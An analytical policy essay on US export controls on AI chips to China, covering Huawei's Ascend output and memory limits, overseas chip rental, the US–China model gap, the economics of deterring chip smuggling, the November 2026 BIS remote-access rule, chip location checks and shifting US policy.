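Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese chipmakers, far ahead of Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu. In the past year Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of compute inside China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Many of the AI chips Huawei has sold so far depended on foreign components. An AI chip consists of one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei has been on an American blacklist since 2019 and can't lawfully buy advanced dies from TSMC. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers anyway, through a company called Sophgo. The usual estimate is that Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies through front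 companies.

By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one. Those chips needed about 2.4 million dies, or 3 million if a fifth failed during packaging. The TSMC dies could have covered nearly all of that, though SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, made some of the dies Huawei used. When engineers took a 910C apart, they found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. So a good part of the "Chinese makers" row in the table comes from another leak in the controls.

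Huawei now has to rely on SMIC, which can't buy EUV machines and fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does with its best current process. SMIC also has trouble with yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre smartphone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies will, because 0.7^(800/137) ≈ 0.12. By the same formula, about 18% of the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C would work, as would about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies.

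This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses dies of about 400 square millimetres. The chip is slower as a result, doing about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, while the 910C managed about three-quarters. SMIC also has a commercial reason to limit Ascend production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* explains that SMIC gave a fairly low share of its capacity to Ascend dies because smaller phone processors made better business sense.

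Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, just before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It expects about 240,000 of them to use Chinese HBM, 750,000 to use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining 510,000 to depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

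Those 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Nvidia will ship more compute in 2026 than the whole world had at the end of 2025. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China could supply to Huawei in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still fewer than Nvidia will make in 2026.

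### One of China's largest sites

Satellite photographs offer a check on these estimates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI sites in China. They counted and measured the cooling units on its roofs, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated the electricity going to the computers. They then assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

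Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the other Chinese sites Epoch reviewed seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One more building should open there in December 2026 and another in early 2028, which would bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

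China has plenty of electricity and needs it. The operating buildings at Horinger draw about 170 megawatts and provide around 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, about half of what H100s themselves would provide by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion.

Horinger is small compared with Colossus 2 but still large in absolute terms. If its Huawei chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, it could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, nearly 30 times the EU's threshold.

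It is doubtful that they can run that well in training. Developers use Nvidia chips through CUDA, software that Nvidia has refined for nearly two decades, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

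Running finished models is easier, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular ones. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with HBM, in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much compute as Horinger.

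Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, the software problem is less serious than DeepSeek's experience suggests.

### Renting what they could not buy

The largest row in the table covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips that Washington would not let them own, which was mostly legal. Export controls generally did not apply when, for example, a Malaysian data centre bought chips for itself and a company in Beijing used them over the internet, as long as the company was not on a sanctions list and did not intend a prohibited use.

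ChinaTalk found the most capacity in South-East Asia. The largest uncertainty in its estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Alibaba and Tencent also have projects in the region, and Chinese companies rent from smaller cloud firms in several other countries. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

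Long-distance delays don't seem to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk thinks they do, but one of its readers objected. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly with each other, but they can all be in the same building in Johor. Only the training data, the instructions and the finished model have to cross the border. China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

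In October 2026 ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gave a forecast that rental would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The American licence rule of 19 November came less than a month later. It covers chip exports, so it should limit new capacity more than the use of chips already in place.

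### Six to nine months

Dan Wang writes in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026) that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lead at "several months or more", with American models ahead in mathematics, coding and long autonomous tasks. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated the two sides equal in models in August but far apart in semiconductors and cloud computing. Their ratings are broad categories, so a half-year lag may have been too small to change the rating for models.

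The gap between American and Chinese models may be widening. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) projected that China would match American models that year. By late November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, described the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months. But the nine-month figure is partly a forecast, and all of these comparisons leave out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released.

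Chinese developers have been fairly open about being short of compute, and their admissions are credible because they are unflattering. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that several industry leaders lowered expectations of overtaking the United States in January 2026. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of doing so within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

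RAND points out that a country with more chips can run more copies of a model for more people, so two countries with equally good models would not necessarily be equally powerful. A country whose best model is six months behind could be much further behind in how much work its AI does.

### Why the gap is smaller than the shortage

A lead of six to nine months is close to what one would expect for a country with seven times the compute, even though it looks small. The compute in frontier training runs grows about fourfold a year. If that were the only source of progress, a developer with a seventh of the compute would be about 17 months behind (4^1.4 ≈ 7). Training methods also improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, and everyone learns them quickly, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the lag shrinks to about nine months (12^0.78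 ≈ 7).

This is only a rough check, because it assumes that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest training runs. But it means a short gap is not by itself evidence that the controls failed.

Chinese companies also train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation that the calculation leaves out. Parekh lists smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models as the three things that kept Chinese companies close to the frontier. Distillation saves a developer some of the compute that the original model required, but it works best for catching up and can't easily put the developer ahead.

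### Did the controls slow China or spur it on?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls are working, that Huawei cannot close the gap with Nvidia, and that China's shortage will get worse as demand grows. It calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more compute than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029. That is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. The Council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. This seems inconsistent with the same forecasts, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia will make this year.

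Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also wants tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation, and thinks the two together could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. It competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would benefit from both.

The opposite view is that the controls created an industry that will eventually make them useless. Scarce compute pushed Chinese developers to design models that need less of it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes shortages and government policy as pushing them to compete on things other than raw capability. Hugging Face reports that efficient models anyone can download are gaining users, and that developers are starting to use Chinese chips to train models as well as run them. Hugging Face hosts such models, so it too has an interest in their success.

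The controls may also be helping Huawei improve its software. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by watching demanding customers run into its limits. Chinese laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips now find the limits of Huawei's software in the same way, and they may share more about their designs with Huawei than American laboratories do with Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Ascend chips faster than their specifications suggest, but that the process is at an early stage.

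The argument from efficiency is weaker than it sounds, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and American laboratories can apply them to seven times as much compute. A better method therefore helps both sides without closing the gap. Efficiency would matter more if the controls were meant to deny China a fixed capability.

The argument that the controls push China to develop substitutes is more serious, but Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. When Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. At least some of Huawei's market therefore comes from Chinese policy and would exist without American controls. Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training when they have a choice, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. So far the substitutes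 have replaced only part of what the controls took away. Whether they will do better after 2030 depends largely on Chinese memory and lithography, and on Huawei's plans to stack dies.

### What would China have had without the controls?

A rough estimate, based on the share of Nvidia's sales that used to go to China, is that the controls have cut the new compute reaching the country by half to two-thirds. Epoch AI puts that share at about 19% while the A800 and H800 were legal, and about 13% in 2024. At those shares, Chinese buyers would get 3.0 to 4.4 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia's 2026 output. They will probably add about 1.6 million inside China, with about 1.1 million coming from all Chinese chipmakers and half a million from smugglers if smuggling continues at its 2025 pace.

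The true effect could easily be smaller. Chinese companies bought extra chips in 2023 because they expected a ban, which inflated the earlier share. They might also have been unable to pay for the missing chips. At about $40,000 for a B300, which counts as 2.5 H100s, those would cost $50 billion to $70 billion. Alibaba, one of the country's biggest investors in AI, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But the lack of money is partly a result of the controls, since a company without chips has less to sell.

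The Russian controls were easier to study because Egorov and colleagues could compare thousands of banned trade flows with thousands that were not banned. No such comparison is possible for China, because no similar country has both a large AI industry and free access to chips. The chip controls also have no clear start date. Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023 and HBM until the end of 2024, and developers keep using chips for years. Models released in 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what happens when the controls bind.

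The best test may have begun in November 2026, when Washington and the American laboratories moved against smuggling, rental and distillation at once. The gap should grow well beyond nine months during 2027 if those leaks were keeping Chinese models close, but stay about the same if efficiency and domestic chips were responsible. The second explanation would also gain support if a Chinese laboratory trained a frontier model entirely on chips with Chinese dies and Chinese memory, if developers kept choosing Ascend chips when they could lawfully buy Nvidia's, or if the black-market price fell without an increase in supply. However, because all three leaks are closing together, a wider gap would not show whether Chinese developers had been relying on American chips or on American models.

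## Could better enforcement stop the smuggling?

Better enforcement could make smuggling AI chips much more expensive, but probably couldn't stop it. Officials would have to seize between a seventh and a half of all smuggled shipments to make the trade unprofitable, and known seizures are far below that. The most promising changes would help the seller or the government quickly notice when chips go missing, since BIS is too small to inspect them all by hand.

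### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler buys a batch of chips at list price and sells it in China at a markup m, where 0.5 means 50% above list. Officials seize the batch with probability p. The smuggler then loses the purchase price and also pays a penalty of f times that price. For each dollar of chips, the expected profit is:

(1 − p) × m − p × (1 + f)

The expected profit is zero when the seizure rate is p = m / (1 + m + f), and smuggling loses money on average at any higher rate. The table gives the break-even seizure rate for markups of 50% and 100%, roughly Epoch AI's range for black-market prices.

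| Markup | No penalty | Penalty equal to the chips' value (f = 1) | Penalty of twice their value (f = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The model probably overestimates how much enforcement is needed, because it leaves out smugglers' other costs. If middlemen and repacking take 20% of the list price, the break-even seizure rate for a 50% markup with no penalty falls from 33% to 20%. Prison also frightens people more than any likely fine, and a seizure that exposes a whole network ends all of that network's future deals.

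When officials seize more chips, chips become scarcer in China and the markup rises until smuggling is profitable again. If the penalty equals the chips' value, smugglers break even at a 100% markup when a third of chips are seized, and at 200% when half are. Enforcement therefore works more like a tax on smuggling than a barrier to it. A Chinese buyer with a fixed budget would get half as many chips at a 200% markup as at 50%. That is useful if the aim is to slow China down, but a buyer who needs only a few hundred chips could still pay the higher price.

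### Catching smugglers too late

Most of the known cases were discovered after the chips had arrived. Discovery at that stage deters less than a seizure in transit, because the smuggler has already been paid. Suppose investigators later catch a smuggler with probability q and impose the same penalty. If m is the markup and f is the penalty, both as fractions of the chips' value, the expected profit is m − q × f, and smuggling is unprofitable only when q exceeds m / f. With a penalty equal to the chips' value, investigators would have to catch half of all smugglers to eliminate the expected profit at a markup of 50%, and all of them at a markup of 100%.

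Epoch AI's central assumption is that 25% of smuggling is detected. If detection always meant seizure, that rate would make smuggling unprofitable at a 50% markup, where the break-even seizure rate is 20% with a penalty equal to the chips' value. But if smuggling is detected only after delivery, the smuggler keeps the proceeds of the sale, and the penalty would have to be twice the chips' value to cancel out a 50% markup and four times their value to cancel out a 100% markup.

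Courts can narrow this gap by confiscating the proceeds as well as imposing a fine. However, authorities often can't seize the money or arrest the people involved. One of the three men charged in the Super Micro case is still at large, and the buyers in China have broken no Chinese law. Even convicting every defendant would not recover the chips already running in a Chinese data centre.

### What BIS has to work with

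BIS is a small agency that controls exports of everything from machine tools to missile parts. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate were worth roughly $12 billion over two years. At markups of 50% to 100%, the trade would have brought in $3 billion to $6 billion a year above list price, at least twelve times BIS's budget. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes an outcry from both parties over proposals to cut the agency's budget.

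In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and only one of them covered South-East Asia. In recent years it has made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods and all countries. In these checks, an official visits a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS also receives nearly 40,000 licence applications a year, so even if officials checked only licensed sales, they could visit at most about 4% of them. They choose the riskiest ones, which helps, but a visit can still fail, as the Super Micro inspection did.

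Seizures are rarer still. Officials seized over $50 million of chips in the Houston investigation, about 0.4% of the estimated $12 billion of smuggled chips. Even if all seizures came to ten times that amount, the seizure rate would be about 4%. To seize one in three smuggled chips at the 2025 pace, officials would have to take billions of dollars' worth a year, mostly in countries where American customs officers have no authority.

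Penalties are easier to raise than seizure rates. US law caps administrative fines at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of under $400,000, whichever is greater. Criminal convictions carry up to 20 years in prison. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, or about 27% of the value of the sales. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over shipments to SMIC, about twice what the equipment was worth. Most of the AI-chip cases have yet to produce a conviction, so there is little evidence of what sentences smugglers will get.

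Large fines should deter manufacturers much more than smugglers, because a manufacturer can't change its name and disappear. Suppose a server maker earns a 10% profit on an order that it suspects is for China. If the fine is twice the order's value, a 5% chance of being caught would cancel the expected profit. But it is hard to prove that the company knew, or had good reason to know, where the servers were going.

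CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that fines are rising and could rise further under bills before Congress, but that the government is doing less training and outreach. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise describes the Commerce Department as stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Reducing outreach may be counterproductive, because exporters screen far more buyers than BIS ever could and are more likely to spot a front company if someone tells them what the latest ones look like.

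### The rule of 19 November 2026

The newest American rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes exporters and data-centre owners do more of the checking. It deals with both smuggling and renting. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026).

To counter smuggling, the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. A smuggler who buys there now has to deceive both the seller and the government before the sale, and the licence application leaves a record that investigators can use later.

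Smugglers may move to other countries, since some of the chips in known cases went through Japan, India or Vietnam. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system. Companies with an American parent don't need a licence for the five countries as long as the exporter reports the sale. That spares the big American cloud companies a lot of paperwork, but it gives smugglers a reason to set up American fronts, as they allegedly did in Tampa.

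The new rule has to restrict renting indirectly, by controlling the chips that go into the data centre, because BIS does not treat providing computing capacity through the cloud as an export. It took that position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will serve a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

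An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying that speed by the bit length gives its TPP, so the limit in H100s is:

- 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,830 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

The limit of 758 H100s would fill about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. It is the same for H200s, because both chips contain the same logic die, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains. At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for extra duties on AI developers. A Chinese company can't train a current frontier model with that many chips, but it could serve many users.

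The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Ten sites sharing one training run would probably count as linked. Running finished models is easier to split, because each site can serve its own users. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence.

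Another gap is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. BIS says these systems don't pose the same security threat, but the same chips can also train language models, and nobody outside the data centre would easily notice the switch. The largest known overseas cluster for a Chinese company serves ByteDance, whose main product, TikTok, depends on recommendations.

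Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that plans to buy next year's chips, but would do little to deter one that already has all it wants. The rule also covers chips whose use changes after delivery, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.

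The rule seems to be having an effect. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run finished models abroad, as one would expect from a limit that restricts large clusters more than scattered small ones.

BIS also closed some of the routes chip designers can use to get advanced chips made abroad. Factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have grounds to think otherwise, and the rule allows fewer such grounds when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. Huawei used this kind of route to obtain TSMC dies through Sophgo.

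### Working out a chip's location from signal delay

A location check could replace some of the inspections that BIS can't make. A landmark, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip uses its built-in secret key to sign the number and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to make a round trip, so a reply that takes t milliseconds must come from within 100 × t kilometres. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. A chip in Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away and would take at least about 20 milliseconds to reply.

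The owner of a chip can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves very little, because a busy network or a roundabout cable can also cause a delay. The method can only show that a chip is within a certain distance of the landmark, so landmarks near a border are less useful. A 4-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi, for example, could come from part of southern China. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals barely reach the inside of a data centre and cheap transmitters can imitate them.

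The method depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted it could use it on an ordinary computer in Singapore while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Extracting the key from a well-designed chip is difficult, and the smuggler would have to do it for every chip. It is easier to keep the chip off the internet so that it never replies.

A chip's failure to reply is still informative, but only if somebody follows it up, because chips also stop replying when their owners have switched them off, not yet unpacked them or put them on an isolated network. If 1% of a million tracked chips failed to reply for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 to look into, but they would at least know which ones. Nvidia could not account for about 50,000 chips at Megaspeed and had to rely on visits and on what Megaspeed let it see. The replica servers in the Super Micro case would have failed such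 a check immediately, since they contained no working chip to sign the reply.

Location checks can shorten the time before a seller refuses a smuggler's next order, though they can't stop the first shipment, because the chips have to disappear before anyone can notice. The Super Micro scheme allegedly ran for about two years, and monthly checks might have ended it after one or two deliveries. A smuggler who depends on repeat orders therefore loses nearly as much from early discovery as from a seizure.

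Location checks don't help against renting. If a company in Beijing rents a chip in Johor and uses it over the internet, the chip will pass every check because it really is in Johor. The checks also don't show what a chip is computing, a limitation that matters more for monitoring under a treaty than for catching smugglers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make checks of this kind compulsory. As of early December 2026, it is close to passing but not yet law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills for the first time. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three of them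 to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking advanced AI chips shipped abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. Only the signals would add something the present system lacks, because inspections would need staff that BIS doesn't have and a signed statement is another document that smugglers could forge.

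The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him otherwise. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this account rests on the memory of Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

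Nvidia's own actions are better evidence that tracking chips is feasible. On 30 November it announced an expansion of its export-control programmes. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) connects the announcement with Jensen Huang's coming testimony to Congress. Nvidia will require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal reports can track processors for US government audits. It is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when Nvidia makes it a condition of sale, although software that honest customers run is easier to build than a system that resists determined smugglers.

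In 2025 Nvidia also argued publicly against building back doors and "kill switches" into chips, because hackers could find and use them. This is a strong argument against a chip that someone can switch off remotely, but for a location check the chip only has to send a signed reply, which gives the landmark no control over it. Any extra code can contain mistakes, so the design would still need outside testing.

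Chip tracking could also hurt Nvidia's sales, because foreign customers might prefer chips that don't send information to an American company. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about alleged tracking functions in the H20. For now foreign customers have few alternatives, since Huawei makes much less compute than Nvidia. The risk will be more serious if Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough to export.

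Nvidia's new requirement should make it harder to smuggle chips through a large cloud company, which needs to stay on good terms with Nvidia. It does much less to stop shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, because they are not Nvidia's cloud customers and don't have to install the software. The Chip Security Act could subject their chips to the same checks, but a shell company that buys two servers and then closes loses nothing when the chips stop responding to the checks.

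## Will governments keep enforcing the restrictions?

Judging by its recent record, the American government probably won't enforce its chip controls steadily over many years. Between January 2025 and November 2026 it tightened them four times and loosened them four times, with smugglers playing no part in the loosening. Officials gave up restrictions in return for money or trade concessions, or because they thought the rules burdened American companies and friendly countries.

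| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Restricts sales of the H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Drops the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extends its blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends that extension for a year | Looser |
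| December 2025–January 2026 | Approves sales of the H200, for a 25% payment | Looser |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for five more countries and limits renting | Tighter |

### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule let eighteen close allies buy chips almost freely and barred nearly all sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. It capped each country in between at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could exceed the cap. These countries included Singapore, Malaysia and Poland, a NATO member.

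The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Eighteen months later, the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for five countries from the middle group. It is unclear how much smuggling the original rule would have prevented in the meantime. That rule exempted buyers of up to about 1,700 H100s a year, so small shell companies could have kept smuggling chips.

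The restriction on the H20 lasted three months. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer sell, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the White House to lift the restriction. In July 2025 the administration agreed to license the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

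In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the much faster H200 to China in return for a 25% cut. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials needed another way to collect the money. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the United States, where the government could charge a 25% tariff. They are made in Taiwan, so there would otherwise have been little reason to ship them through the United States.

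### What Beijing let its companies buy

China then became the main obstacle to sales. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had American licences but deliveries were still negligible. In August, Beijing began to grant import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

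Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. Beijing seems to have wanted its leading companies to get some Nvidia chips without Huawei losing many customers.

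In late August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, but it went on to sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number the Commerce Department had approved by May.

The sales have since stopped. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, told analysts on 17 November that the company's forecasts no longer included any. But Washington hasn't withdrawn its permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said three days later that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military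 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). As of early December 2026, Nvidia has not resumed sales, but it could do so without any change in the rules.

### Why the policy keeps changing

Income from the sales gives the US government a small incentive to allow them. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion would raise $600 million, which is trivial for the Treasury but about two and a half times BIS's annual budget.

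Trade bargaining matters much more. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions shortly before meeting Chinese leaders, and the November rule came out on the day he left for Asia. Such restrictions are useful in negotiations only if he can later lift them, and a control that Beijing can remove by making concessions serves to pressure China rather than to deny it the technology. Allowing H20 sales to China again in exchange for magnets was a fairly clear example.

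China has a chokepoint of its own, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025 it answered American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and within weeks carmakers in several countries had to halt production lines. In October it announced much broader controls, which would have covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. These controls closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a truce, under which China suspended the October controls for a year and the United States suspended the extension of its blacklist.

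China could still cut off mineral supplies. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry has also threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule. The United States and its allies will need years before they can refine enough of these materials themselves. Until then, any serious tightening of chip controls risks shutting their own factories.

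Controls also cost allies money and weaken their trust in the United States. Taiwan's leaders have been uneasy about restricting the industry that made the island's stock market the world's fifth largest, according to *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, 2026). In June 2026, allies saw how suddenly American policy can hurt them. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. It suggests that such countries protect themselves partly by using models anyone can download, and the leading developers of those are now Chinese.

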